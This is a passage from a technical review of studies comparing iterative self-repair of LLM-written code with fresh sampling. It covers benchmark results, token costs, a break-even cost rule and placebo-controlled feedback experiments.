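| Llama 4 Scout | 75.6 | 87.2 | 89.6 | 65.4 | 80.5 | 83.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 87.2 | 92.7 | 93.9 | 72.0 | 88.7 | 92.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 87.8 | 92.1 | 92.7 | 70.8 | 85.6 | 88.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.6 | 95.7 | 96.3 | 63.8 | 91.8 | 93.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.2 | 86.6 | 90.2 | 66.5 | 89.1 | 92.2 |

Revision improved every model, by 4.9 to 17.1 points on HumanEval and by 16.0 to 30.0 on MBPP. The first two revisions produced 76 to 95% of the total gain. These figures compare revision with a single attempt, so they include any gain that retrying without feedback would also have produced.

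Some of the gain also has little to do with debugging. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest gain on HumanEval partly because it started so low. Arimbur attributes the low start to reasoning text in its replies, which sometimes interfered with extracting the code. When Arimbur turned on Qwen3's reasoning mode, the share of correct first programs fell from 87.8% to 75.0% because stray text caused syntax errors. Revision then gained 14.0 points instead of 4.9, but the final score was still lower than without reasoning. Better code extraction would have fixed most of these failures without another call to the model.

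On MBPP, feedback may also supply information that the description left out. In the Self-Debug experiments, Chen and colleagues found that more than 10% of the initial MBPP programs needed only a different order of arguments or different argument types. A failing test shows the expected order, which a fresh sample from the description alone could match only by chance.

Arimbur also tried three revision prompts on HumanEval, with up to two revisions. The first gave only the error and asked for a fix. The second asked the model to explain the bug in a sentence or two before fixing it. The third asked for a step-by-step diagnosis of what the error shows, what caused it and how to fix it. The step-by-step prompt produced the largest gain for every model. Llama 3.3 70B gained 6.7, 11.0 and 12.2 points from the three prompts in that order, and Qwen3 gained 3.7, 6.1 and 7.3. The 8B model gained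 only 1.8 points more from the third prompt than from the first.

The size of the advantage is uncertain because scores varied between runs, even though all the runs used greedy decoding, which should give the same program every time. The 70B model's first-program score was 81.1%, 82.9% or 84.1% in different runs. With the plain prompt, the model reached 90.9% after two revisions in the main experiment and 87.8% in the prompt experiment, a difference of about five tasks. Arimbur thinks the hosting service may have served slightly different versions of the model.

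Other experiments showed less benefit from step-by-step prompts. Dai and colleagues measured a gain of 3.1 points on 100 tasks with Claude 3.5. On the Java tasks, Lalonde and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini fixed 42 of 50 programs with the step-by-step prompt and 43 without it, and each successful repair cost 2.4 times as much with it. Dai and colleagues left DeepSeek-R1 out of their prompt tests because such prompts matter less for models that reason before every answer.

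### Wrong answers are the hardest to fix

Repair rates depend strongly on the type of error. In Arimbur's experiments, the models repaired about 77% of name errors (the program uses a variable or function that doesn't exist), about 66% of syntax errors and about 45% of assertion errors (the program runs but gives the wrong answer). The rate for assertion errors was higher on MBPP, about 63%. The message for a name error includes the missing name, while the message for an assertion error may show only that the answer was wrong.

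Zhang and Kothari found the same pattern on harder problems. They took the 32 LeetCode problems that four models had failed most often and gave the models up to ten rounds in Python and in Java. For a wrong answer, the feedback contained the failing input, the expected output and the actual output. For a program that was too slow, it contained only a request to make the algorithm faster. They counted an error as fixed if the next program passed more tests, even if it still failed some. By this generous measure, the models fixed 83% of runtime errors in Python but only 34% of wrong answers and 19% of programs that were too slow. The 83% is based on only 29 errors, and in Java the models fixed only 4 of 17 runtime errors.

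Two cases show how the value of test feedback can depend on the error. On one problem, OpenAI's o4-mini computed a minimum cost by trying a few candidate values, and its first program passed 98.3% of the tests. The failing input exposed a missing candidate, so the model added more and reached 99.1%. After failing on another input, it added more candidates and passed every test on the third try. On another problem, DeepSeek-R1 wrote programs that were too slow in ten consecutive rounds, nine of which passed 99.56% of the tests. The fix needed a different algorithm, and feedback that the program was too slow didn't help the model find one.

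As models improve, most of the remaining failures are wrong answers, which show up as assertion failures. In *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures*, Adnan and Kuhn (2026) gave four Qwen2.5 models up to five revisions per problem. After the final revision, assertion failures made up 79% of the remaining failures on BigCodeBench (Python tasks that call many libraries), 93% on LiveCodeBench and all of them on HumanEval.

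Suppose the mistake is equally likely to be in any of 32 lines. Finding the line takes log₂ 32 = 5 bits of information, and a pass/fail verdict carries at most one bit, usually much less. If exactly one of 1,000 equally plausible edits is correct and a model tries one, the verdict will almost certainly be "fail", and on average it carries about 0.011 bits. The returned value gives at least as much information as the verdict, because the verdict can be worked out from it, and a full trace gives at least as much as the returned value for the same reason. These are limits on what a perfect reader could learn from the feedback. A model may learn less, because a long trace can distract it from the part that matters.

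To test this, Adnan and Kuhn ran the failing program and wrote the real values of its variables as comments beside each line. They took the tasks on which the ordinary loop had ended in an assertion failure and generated up to six more programs for each, either as fresh samples or in a new revision loop with these traces. On BigCodeBench, the traces solved 299 of 1,014 tasks and the fresh samples solved 227, though the abstract gives a smaller lead of 26.7% to 22.4%. On HumanEval, the traces solved 21 of 40 tasks and the fresh samples solved 20. On LiveCodeBench, the fresh samples solved 29 of 449 tasks and the traces solved 22, a difference that could be due to chance.

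The results fit the explanation that a trace helps when the model has the right idea but made a slip in writing the code. On a contest problem, the algorithm itself is often wrong, and the trace then accurately records what the wrong algorithm did. Revision with the traces of all failing tests solved 261 of the BigCodeBench tasks, fewer than revision with the trace of one. The experiment doesn't show that fresh samples beat ordinary revision, because it only included tasks on which ordinary revision had already failed.

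### What each extra round gains

Arimbur's counts show that each round of revision fixed a smaller share of the remaining failures. On HumanEval, the seven models failed 229 times on the first program. The first revision fixed 34% of those failures, the second 14% of what was left, the third 12% and the fourth 4%.

Fresh samples would also solve a declining share of the remaining tasks, because the easier tasks leave the pool first. By a rough estimate from the beta formula in the previous section, if fresh samples had matched the first program and the first revision, the next three would have solved about 22%, 16% and 13% of the remaining tasks. The later revisions did worse than that. However, this estimate isn't a measurement of fresh sampling on these tasks, and greedy decoding probably hurt the revisions by making the model more likely to repeat itself.

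Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, turn the decline into a score for comparing models. They fit the effectiveness of attempt t with E(t) = E₀e^(−λt), where E₀ is the success rate of the first program and λ is the rate of decay. Effectiveness halves every ln 2/λ attempts. On HumanEval, GPT-3.5 Turbo had λ = 1.33, a half-life of about half an attempt, and Qwen2.5-Coder had λ = 0.46, a half-life of one and a half attempts. Most of the 18 models lost 60 to 80% of their effectiveness within two or three attempts. The curve fit some models poorly, and one model solved too many tasks too quickly to fit at all. Since fresh sampling also has diminishing returns, a high λ alone doesn't show that a model is bad at using feedback.

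Some models keep improving after two or three rounds. Dai and colleagues saw most models level off by the third round, but Zhang and Kothari found that the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini kept solving more problems over ten rounds, while DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 mini, which don't reason before answering, often stopped improving after one or two. DeepSeek-R1 had solved none of the 32 hard problems in the baseline test, but solved 68.8% of them in Python within ten rounds. Some of that gain would have come from retrying alone, because the researchers chose problems that these same models had failed to solve. They didn't compare revision with fresh samples, so how much is unknown.

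Reasoning models were also better at using a failing input. In Python, DeepSeek-R1 followed 60% of its wrong answers with a program that passed more tests, and o4-mini did so for 52%, compared with 29% for DeepSeek-V3 and 24% for GPT-4.1 mini. This suggests that stopping rules based on older models may stop newer ones too early.

### Splitting ten attempts between breadth and depth

A system can combine sampling and revision by generating several patches in each round. In *The Art of Repair*, Vallecillos Ruiz, Hort and Moonen (2025) allowed ten patches per bug and compared seven ways of dividing them, from one round of ten to ten rounds of one. They tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on two sets of Java bugs: 164 from a Java version of HumanEval and 217 from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in open-source projects. After each round the system showed the model the code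 of one failing test, or the compiler's error, and asked it to improve its top-ranked patch.

Revision helped the original models considerably. On Defects4J, Llama 3.1 fixed 28 bugs when it generated ten patches at once and 74 when it generated two patches per round for five rounds. On the HumanEval bugs, the best results on average came from splitting the ten patches over three rounds, either as six, two and two or as four, three and three. Using more rounds sometimes gave worse results.

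The batch of ten was a weak baseline, however, because the researchers generated it with beam search, which keeps the most probable texts instead of drawing at random, so the patches tend to be very similar. On the HumanEval bugs, the original models' first patch accounted for at least 80% of the bugs they fixed, and later patches added little. Random sampling at a higher temperature would probably have fixed more bugs.

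After fine-tuning on 1,000 bug fixes, DeepSeek-Coder fixed 97 Defects4J bugs when it wrote ten patches at once but only 63 when it wrote two in each of five rounds. The training examples paired a buggy function with its fix and included no rounds of feedback, so the models got better at the first patch and worse at using test results. Vallecillos Ruiz and colleagues suspect overfitting. Their counts are slightly too high, because 131 of the 3,298 passing patches they checked by hand were wrong.

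### Four revisions against five fresh samples

Arimbur also compared the revision loop with five fresh samples per task on HumanEval, using four of the models. The 8B model did better with fresh samples, the 70B model and Scout did better with revision, and Qwen3 did equally well with both. Revision used fewer tokens for every model, and Arimbur concluded that revision becomes the better strategy as models get stronger.

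The token comparison has a serious problem because the revision loop stopped as soon as a program passed, but the sampling run didn't. Arimbur scored the sampling run with the pass@k formula on five samples, which requires all five programs for every task. The token counts support this, since the 70B model used more tokens on sampling than the 8B model, although it solved far more tasks with its first program and would have stopped earlier if sampling had ended at the first pass.

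With the same stopping rule, sampling from the 70B model should have used between 67,000 and 78,000 tokens. Its five samples per task used 231,000 tokens in total, or 46,200 per round over all 164 tasks. The first program fails on about 17.1% of tasks, and 9.1% remain unsolved after five. If the second sample solved every remaining task that any of the five solves, the total would be 1 + 0.171 + 3 × 0.091 = 1.44 rounds, or 67,000 tokens. If only the fifth sample solved anything new, it would be 1 + 4 × 0.171 = 1.68 rounds, or 78,000 tokens. The last column gives the same estimate for the other models.

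| Model | Revision: solved | Revision: tokens | Five samples: solved | Five samples: tokens reported | Five samples: estimated tokens with stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 195,000 | 79.9% | 219,000 | 85,000–101,000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 112,000 | 90.9% | 231,000 | 67,000–78,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 155,000 | 86.0% | 255,000 | 85,000–101,000 |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 102,000 | 92.7% | 223,000 | 60,000–66,000 |

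With stopping, fresh sampling is cheaper for all four models. This estimate assumes that the first sample succeeds as often as the greedy first program, which may be slightly optimistic at a temperature of 0.8. It also assumes that programs for hard tasks are no longer than the others. They probably are longer, but even at the high end of the 70B estimate, sampling would cost as much as revision only if they were about 2.7 times as long.

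By the same arithmetic, each revision by the 70B model used about 900 tokens, compared with about 280 for a fresh sample, because the revision prompt also contains the failed program and the error. Arimbur says revision saves tokens because it writes only the corrected function while sampling writes a complete solution, but in this loop the corrected function is a complete solution.

The 70B model's remaining lead of 2.4 points, or four tasks, is smaller than the five-task difference between two runs of the same revision prompt, so it could easily be noise. The same is true of the 8B model's lead in the other direction. The two strategies also used different temperatures, 0 for revision and 0.8 for sampling, so the experiment can't separate the effect of feedback from the effect of randomness. Arimbur scored both strategies on the same tests, but only the revision prompts included error messages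 from them. A deployed system could report errors only from the visible tests.

If sampling had continued until it used as many tokens as revision, the extra 34,000 to 45,000 tokens would have been enough for roughly eight to eleven more samples on each of the 15 tasks the 70B model hadn't solved. Nobody has checked whether those samples would have solved four more tasks. But the revision loop in this comparison used the plain prompt. With the step-by-step prompt, the 70B model reached 96.3% after two revisions, solving nine more tasks than the five fresh samples did. Arimbur's results for that prompt don't include token counts.

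## A fresh sample against a revision at the same cost

A system that holds one failed program and has budget left can buy either a fresh sample or a revision. Let p be the chance that the fresh sample is correct and s its cost, and let q and r be the chance and the cost for the revision. If the costs are equal, the better buy is whichever is more likely to succeed. Otherwise the system should revise when

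q / r > p / s

that is, when a revision offers more chance of success per unit of cost.

The rule follows from comparing the two possible orders. Suppose the system stops at the first success and tries both options if it has to. The order doesn't change the chance of solving the task, so only the expected cost matters. Revising first has an expected cost of r + (1 − q)s, because the system draws a fresh sample only if the revision fails. Sampling first has an expected cost of s + (1 − p)r. Revising first therefore costs less exactly when qs > pr, which is the same rule. A revision that costs 1.5 times as much as a fresh sample has to be 1.5 times as likely to succeed to be worth trying first.

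### Each failure lowers both chances

Each failure is evidence that the task is hard, so it lowers both q and p, the chance that the next fresh sample succeeds. Which one falls faster depends on how well each strategy works on hard tasks.

In an invented benchmark, 60% of the tasks are easy and 40% are hard. On an easy task, a fresh sample succeeds with probability 0.6 and a revision with probability 0.4. On a hard task, the probabilities are 0.02 and 0.08. Out of 100 tasks, the first sample fails on 24 of the 60 easy ones and about 39 of the 40 hard ones, so after one failure the chance that the task is easy drops from 60% to 38%. The next fresh sample then succeeds with probability 0.38 × 0.6 + 0.62 × 0.02 = 0.240. The table continues this calculation.

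| Failed fresh samples so far | Chance that the task is easy | Next fresh sample succeeds | Revision succeeds | Revision, per unit of cost, if it costs 1.5 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 0.240 | 0.202 | 0.134 |
| 2 | 20% | 0.136 | 0.144 | 0.096 |
| 3 | 9% | 0.074 | 0.110 | 0.073 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.043 | 0.093 | 0.062 |

When a revision costs the same as a fresh sample, revision is the better choice from the second failure onward. If a revision costs 1.5 times as much, it becomes as cost-effective as a fresh sample only after the third failure.

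Revision overtakes fresh sampling in this example because it is four times as good on hard tasks and only two-thirds as good on easy ones. If it were two-thirds as good on both, it would stay behind after any number of failures. A run of failures is therefore a reason to revise only if revision loses less of its effectiveness than fresh sampling does on the tasks that remain, which has to be measured experimentally.

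The same numbers show why the size of the budget matters. The next table gives coverage when the whole budget goes to fresh samples and when it goes to one program followed by revisions.

| Budget, in fresh samples | All fresh samples | One program, then revisions at the same price | One program, then revisions at 1.5 times the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 61.6% | 64.3% | 58.2% |
| 7 | 65.2% | 75.1% | 68.8% |
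| 10 | 67.3% | 81.2% | 75.1% |

With a budget of two programs, fresh sampling beats revision, 52.0% to 49.5%. As the budget grows, both methods solve nearly all the easy tasks, so the difference between them depends mostly on the hard ones.

The table overstates the value of revision, though, because it assumes that every revision of a failed program has the same independent chance of success. A program built on the wrong idea may still fail after ten revisions. The one-step rule undervalues a fresh sample, because it ignores that a failed sample provides a new program to revise.

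### Repair trees

Olausson and colleagues measured both effects in 2023, comparing revision with fresh samples for Code Llama 13B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They used HumanEval and 300 problems from APPS: 60 introductory, 180 interview-level and 60 competition-level.

Each run formed a *repair tree* with the task description as its root. The model writes a number of initial programs, which form the first level of branches. Each program that fails its tests gets one or more written explanations of the bug, and each explanation leads to one or more revised programs. The tree ends there, so the model never revises a revision. In most of the experiments, the model wrote the explanation and the revised program in one reply, so the tree can be described by the number of initial programs and the number of revisions per failing program.

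A tree with 10 initial programs and one revision of each contains up to 20 programs, so its baseline is the pass rate of 20 fresh samples. A tree with 2 initial programs and 10 revisions of each contains up to 22, so its baseline is the pass rate of 22 fresh samples. Because running a separate batch of trees for every combination would have cost too much, the study generated one very large tree per task, with 50 initial programs, and drew 1,000 random smaller trees from it for each combination.

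For GPT-4 on APPS, a tree of 10 programs with one revision each scored 1.05 times the fresh-sampling baseline, while a tree of 2 programs with 10 revisions each scored 0.97 times the baseline. A ratio of 1.05 would raise a pass rate of 60% to 63%. The best setting beat fresh sampling by 8% for GPT-4 on APPS and by 10% for Code Llama on HumanEval. GPT-3.5 gained at most 3% on HumanEval, where it already solved most of the tasks, and gained a little on APPS only in the trees with the most initial programs.

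Generating more initial programs improved the result relative to the baseline for every model, but generating more revisions of the same program usually didn't help enough to justify the extra computation. Olausson and colleagues think a larger set of initial programs is more likely to include one that is close enough to correct for a revision to fix.

The study's own data support this. In a later part of the study, GPT-4 explained the bug in each of 40 failed GPT-4 programs twice, then generated 25 revisions from each explanation. Of the 80 explanations, 41 led to no correct revisions and 18 led to 25 correct ones. For 16 of the 40 programs, all 50 revisions failed. Revisions that tend to succeed or fail together are worth much less than the independent tries in the table above.

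The study did not separate visible tests from hidden ones, which favors revision. Its revision prompts, like those in Arimbur's comparison, included error messages from the same tests that judged the final program.

### Better explanations of the bug

Olausson and colleagues suspected that models were worse at explaining their bugs than at fixing them, so they had a stronger model write the explanations. Code Llama's revisions on HumanEval passed 9.1% of the time with its own explanations, 20.1% with GPT-3.5's and 39.3% with GPT-4's. On APPS, GPT-3.5's revisions passed 4.7% of the time with its own explanations and 11.5% with GPT-4's. Revising with a stronger model's explanations beat drawing fresh samples from the weaker model at every budget.

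The baseline in that experiment is the weaker model alone. A user who can pay GPT-4 to explain a bug could also pay it to write a new program, and counting programs or tokens does not account for the higher price of GPT-4's text. The experiment is good evidence that the quality of explanations limits revision, but weaker evidence that paying GPT-4 for them is the best use of the money.

The last experiment replaced the model's explanations with human ones. Sixteen people, nearly all graduate students, wrote two explanations for each of the 40 failed GPT-4 programs. They could see the error message and two of GPT-4's explanations while they worked. GPT-4 then wrote all the revisions.

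| Source of the explanation | Introductory | Interview | Competition | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 42.6% | 19.3% | 3.7% | 33.3% |
| Human | 62.2% | 45.7% | 14.7% | 52.6% |

Each figure is the share of revisions that passed. Human explanations helped relatively more on the harder problems, although the competition row is based on three tasks. The researchers read all the explanations and judged 32 of GPT-4's 80 to be obviously inaccurate, compared with 7 of the 80 human ones. People were also somewhat more willing to recommend a large change, such as a different algorithm, and they sometimes said they were unsure, which GPT-4 never did.

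The 2023 version of GPT-4 is several generations old, and current models are surely better at explaining their bugs. They are also better at writing the program in the first place, and Olausson and colleagues noticed that the two abilities improve together. They found no simple way to predict whether revision or fresh sampling would do better on a given set of tasks. Before any revision, GPT-3.5 did about as well on the introductory APPS problems as on HumanEval, yet revision beat fresh sampling only on HumanEval.

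### Three turns on contest problems

Zheng and colleagues studied the same question on harder problems, using the 165 test problems of CodeContests and the 1,000 test problems of TACO, a collection sorted into five levels of difficulty. They allowed at most three programs per conversation, and the model saw only the visible tests. The table shows the share of CodeContests problems solved when the system could generate three programs and submit one.

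| Model | Three fresh samples | One conversation of up to three turns | Three fresh samples with planning | Three turns with planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27.6% | 23.1% | 29.0% | 31.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 27.3% | 29.5% | 28.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 32.9% | 35.4% | 31.8% | 40.1% |

Simply extending the conversation lowered GPT-4o's score by 4.5 points, or about seven problems, and slightly raised the scores of the two Llama models. At a higher temperature, the 70B model's gain disappeared, and both strategies scored 24.1%.

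"Planning" means prompts that have the model reason about the problem in words, for example by explaining the example inputs or outlining helper functions. For the Llama 3.1 models, it worked best to leave these prompts out of the first turn and add them only after a program had failed, so the extra text went to the problems that needed it. When both methods used planning, revision did better than fresh sampling for all three models, and by a wide margin for the largest, though the budget doesn't count the planning text.

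More detailed feedback improved revision much less than planning prompts did. Zheng and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 70B with 300 programs per problem and up to 100 submissions, and varied the feedback it received on failed programs. Fresh samples solved 53.5% of the problems. Revision solved 55.9% when the model was told only that its program had failed, 54.8% when it saw the values of the program's variables from a debugger, and 56.2% when it also saw the failing tests. Adding planning prompts to the failing tests raised this to 59.6%.

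Zheng and colleagues conclude that programs for contest problems usually fail because the model has misunderstood how to solve the problem, and a precise bug report can't help much with that. They also found that the more detailed the feedback, the more similar each program was to the previous one in the conversation. This similarity is useful if the error is a slip but harmful if the whole approach is wrong. None of these models had special training in using feedback (see "Training models to use test feedback").

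The two strategies don't solve quite the same problems. Zheng and colleagues also ran 200 conversations with the 70B model on each CodeContests training problem, with planning after a failure. The model solved 7,238 problems, 1,105 of them only after a revision and 485 only with a first program. The comparison isn't equal in cost, because the revisions were extra programs, but 485 is still a sizeable number.

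### Reasoning models

None of the models discussed so far reasoned at length before answering. Reasoning models might be expected to make better use of a failed test, and they did so more often than other models in Zhang and Kothari's ten-round experiments. But when researchers compare fresh samples with revision using the same number of programs, fresh samples still tend to do better.

The most recent test on strong models comes from *InteractBench* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a set of 322 interactive contest problems. In these problems, the program has to learn about hidden input by asking a judge program questions, such as the sum of part of a list, and find the answer within a fixed number of questions. The paper compares five fresh samples with one program and up to four revisions of it.

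The two runs had slightly different scores on the first program, so the last two columns show the share of initially failed tasks that each strategy solved with its remaining four programs.

| Model | Five fresh samples | One program, up to four revisions | Failures recovered by four fresh samples | Failures recovered by four revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 70.5% | 67.7% | 36% | 31% |
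| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 51.3% | 49.1% | 27% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, without reasoning | 26.2% | 22.7% | 13% | 11% |
| Qwen3-14B, with reasoning | 12.1% | 7.1% | 7% | 2% |
| Qwen3-14B, without reasoning | 3.7% | 1.9% | 3% | 1% |

Four fresh samples recovered more tasks than four revisions for all five models. Revisions recovered 76% to 87% as many tasks as fresh samples for GPT-5.2 and the DeepSeek models, but well under half as many for the small Qwen model. By the break-even rule, a GPT-5.2 revision would be worthwhile if it cost less than about 0.87 times as much as a fresh sample.

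Among the GPT-5.2 programs that still failed, compile errors fell from about 6 after the first program to 1 after the fifth, and violations of the question format fell from about 21 to 4. Wrong answers fell only from about 92 to 65. Crashes rose from about 2 to 14, so some revisions apparently replaced one fault with another.

Smaller models show the same pattern. Verma found that fresh samples beat revision at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters and matched it at 7 billion. Arimbur also found that revision became more competitive as models got stronger, though this result has the token-counting problems described in the previous section.

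Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, studied why fresh samples do better than revisions. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and two small open reasoning models on 167 recent problems from LiveCodeBench, allowing each strategy up to eight programs. To choose among the fresh samples, the system ran each one on the visible tests and on extra tests written by Gemini, then submitted the one that passed the most. Fresh sampling did better for every model. Revision did better when the prompt contained only the latest program than when it contained the whole history. With the whole history, Gemini's score stayed flat however many programs it wrote.

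They tested three explanations for fresh sampling's lead. One was that choosing among several programs gives fresh sampling an unfair advantage, since a revision loop normally submits whatever it wrote last. Choosing among a revision loop's programs in the same way narrowed the gap but did not close it. It helped because some loops had written a correct program and then broken it. Another explanation was that long prompts confuse the model. They put up to 32,000 tokens of unrelated code in front of the problem, and Gemini solved 63.2% of the problems with one sample, compared with 62.2% without the extra text.

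The explanation that held up was a lack of variety. Revised programs were more alike than fresh samples on two measures of similarity. On one problem where it kept failing the same visible test, Gemini 2.5 Pro submitted an identical program in rounds five, seven and eight. The models also reasoned much less once the prompt contained an earlier answer. When the prompt included the full history, Gemini 2.5 Flash eventually used fewer than 2,000 reasoning tokens per program.

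That drop in reasoning complicates the comparison, because Gu and colleagues matched the strategies on the number of programs. Revisions with less reasoning use fewer tokens, so the gap would probably be smaller at an equal number of tokens, though it is unclear by how much. A revision the model has barely reasoned about may not be worth generating, however few tokens it uses.

Results at unequal budgets are harder to interpret. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *S*, compared 16 fresh samples with one program and up to two revisions on 511 LiveCodeBench problems. Revision scored higher for GPT-4o mini (51.7% against 46.6%) and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder (59.5% against 55.9%). Fresh samples scored higher for the reasoning models, OpenAI's o1-mini (81.6% against 79.9%) and QwQ-32B-Preview (67.3% against 59.3%). With revision, QwQ-32B-Preview scored below the 62.1% it reached with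 a single program.

The system chose among the sixteen samples by running them on generated inputs and picking from the largest group that behaved alike. A common mistake can form the largest group, which put fresh sampling at a disadvantage. GPT-4o mini, a much weaker model, revised the reasoning models' programs, so we can conclude little from the reversal about how well o1-mini or QwQ can use feedback.

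### Harder tasks

In the invented benchmark, revision won because it held up better on hard tasks. The evidence on whether it really does is divided.

In the 2023 data from Olausson and colleagues, revision got less reliable as the problems got harder. The table gives the share of revised programs on APPS that passed.

| Model that writes and fixes the program | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
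|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 13B | 2.8% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 13.7% | 4.2% | 1.5% |
| GPT-4 | 28.8% | 8.7% | 8.6% |

Fresh samples also get worse on harder problems, and for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 they got worse faster than revision did, so the relative gain from revision grew with difficulty. On competition problems, GPT-3.5 did up to 34% better with revision than with the same number of fresh samples, though from a low base. Code Llama gained less from revision on harder problems. The relative gain from revision can grow with difficulty only if the model has some chance of fixing a hard program.

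For Gemini 2.5 Flash, on the other hand, Gu and colleagues found that the advantage of fresh samples was largest on the hard problems. Differences in test feedback probably explain part of the disagreement. In the 2023 study, the model received failures from the complete test suite. In the LiveCodeBench experiment, it received failures only from the visible tests, so a program that passed them got no further feedback even if it was wrong.

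Gu and colleagues checked this by also showing the models errors from the hidden tests, which a real system couldn't do. Revision then matched fresh sampling for Gemini 2.5 Flash and the 14-billion-parameter model, but not for the 7-billion one. On the hard problems, fresh samples still did as well or better. Complete tests evidently help revision a lot, but they didn't restore the advantage it had shown with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

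Zheng and colleagues found that planning prompts help more on harder problems. With 300 programs per problem, Llama 3.1 70B solved 11.8% of the hardest TACO problems using three turns and planning prompts, against 9.0% without the prompts. On the easiest problems, it solved 59.8% with the prompts and 60.2% without them. This fits their view that solving hard problems depends more on better ideas about the solution than on better debugging.

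Resampling helps some models more than others on hard problems. On the hardest quarter or so of InteractBench, Gemini 3 Pro went from 36.7% with one sample to 59.7% with five, while GPT-5.2 went from 34.0% to 49.2%. A revision would therefore have to be considerably better for Gemini than for GPT-5.2 to beat a fresh sample. The break-even point depends on both the model and the tasks.

### Larger budgets

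In most of these studies, fresh samples do better than revision when the budget is small. Olausson and colleagues found little or no gain from revision when the budget allowed only a few programs, and somewhat larger gains as it increased. Zheng and colleagues found a similar shift with two sizes of Llama 3.1. Each row of the table compares fresh samples with conversations of up to three turns, without planning prompts. The number of submissions is always a third of the number of programs.

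| Programs per problem | 8B, fresh samples | 8B, three turns | 70B, fresh samples | 70B, three turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.7% | 7.0% | 24.1% | 24.1% |
| 300 | 28.0% | about 30% | 53.5% | 56.2% |

A lead of two or three points on 165 problems is four or five problems, which is weak evidence by itself. The lead is in the same direction as the results from the 2023 study and the invented benchmark.

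In both studies, a bigger budget went to more conversations or more initial programs, and each conversation stayed short. With 300 programs, the Llama models had 100 starting points and revised each at most twice. Neither study supports spending a large budget on one long conversation. GPT-4's result on APPS is evidence against it, since 10 programs with one revision each beat fresh sampling, while 2 programs with 10 revisions each did worse than fresh sampling.

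The feedback given to systems with very large budgets can also vary in how much it reveals. Ficek and colleagues' contest system passes the results of each round's submissions on to the next round. On the 2025 Olympiad problems, where the judge awards points for each subtask, the scores of both their general-purpose models kept rising over five rounds. On the 2025 world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, where the judge reports only whether a program passed everything, the larger model went from solving 9.0 of the 12 problems to 9.6 in two rounds and then stopped improving.

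The researchers suggest that a bare pass or fail gives the model too little information. The remaining two or three problems may instead have been too hard for it. In both contests, the gains also combine the effects of feedback and of the extra programs in each round.

### A clear win at matched tokens

One recent experiment does show retries with added information beating fresh samples while using fewer tokens in total. *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026) studied models that write short programs to control a robot. The researchers collected 252 failed attempts and gave the model up to five retries, either with the original prompt or with a short piece of written guidance added. Guided retries recovered 85.3% of the failures and plain retries recovered 68.3%, a difference of 17 points (95% confidence interval 9.9 to 24.2).

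With every prompt and completion token counted, guided retries led by 15.9 points when each failure had a budget of 2,000 tokens and by 14.7 points at 5,000. This comparison matches token use more strictly than most of the other studies did. It also directly measures the quantity in the break-even rule, because every task in the set had already failed once.

However, the lead didn't depend on identifying what had gone wrong. Guidance chosen for a different kind of failure did about as well as guidance matched to the actual failure, and so did a fixed text used after every failure. The guidance probably contained useful information about robot tasks in general, which the model could have received before its first attempt.

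## What the feedback adds beyond another try

A revision prompt gives the model another try, its previous program, the information that this program was wrong, and usually a test result. As the first section noted, another try helps by itself, so revision can beat a single attempt even if the feedback doesn't help.

Medical researchers have the same difficulty because many patients get better without treatment, so they give some patients a placebo, a pill that looks like the drug but doesn't contain it. For code, the placebo is a prompt with the failed program and a notice that it is incorrect, but no information about how it failed. The full feedback prompt would also include the test result, such as the 54 that program A returned in the worked example.

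Comparing fresh samples with a single attempt measures the value of retrying. Comparing the placebo, in which the model sees its failed program but no real test results, with fresh samples measures the effect of seeing that program. Comparing real test results with the placebo measures the value of the information in those results.

A good placebo for test feedback can be hard to make. In an experiment on models that write formal proofs, *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (2026) replaces the proof checker's message with a wrong one that has the same type of error and a similar length. For 37 of 137 problems with one model, the "wrong" message was identical to the correct one. (Gehring and colleagues tried random feedback on a model trained to use test results; see "Training models to use test feedback".)

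### Four kinds of retry

Verma applied the placebo design to Qwen2.5-Coder models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, using the 378 tasks of MBPP+, a version of MBPP with more tests. Each model wrote one program per task, then retried each failed task up to eight times, stopping at the first success. All four kinds of retry started from the same failed programs. The table shows the share of tasks solved by the end and the number of output tokens used.

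| What the retry prompt adds to the description | 1.5B: solved | 1.5B: tokens | 3B: solved | 3B: tokens | 7B: solved | 7B: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (fresh sample) | 74.9% | 63,000 | 77.8% | 76,000 | 82.0% | 49,000 |
| Failed program and a notice (placebo) | 68.8% | 90,000 | 70.9% | 89,000 | 80.2% | 59,000 |
| Failed program and test result | 68.8% | 129,000 | 73.5% | 84,000 | 81.0% | 55,000 |
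| Failed program, test result and a request to diagnose the bug first | 68.8% | 345,000 | 74.3% | 284,000 | 82.8% | 122,000 |

The 1.5B model solved 56.6% of the tasks with its first program. Fresh samples raised this by 18.3 points without any feedback. Showing the model its failed program with a notice raised it by only 12.2 points, the gain mentioned in the first section, which is 6.1 points or 23 tasks fewer than fresh sampling. Adding the test result made no difference.

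At 3B, showing the model its failed program lowered the score by 6.9 points, and adding the test result raised it by 2.6. At 7B, the loss was about 2 points and the gain 0.8. The losses from showing the program at 1.5B and 3B were too large to be chance, but none of the gains from test results were large enough to rule it out. The test results came from the same tests used to score the programs, which should have favored feedback, so a scoring disadvantage doesn't explain its weak results.

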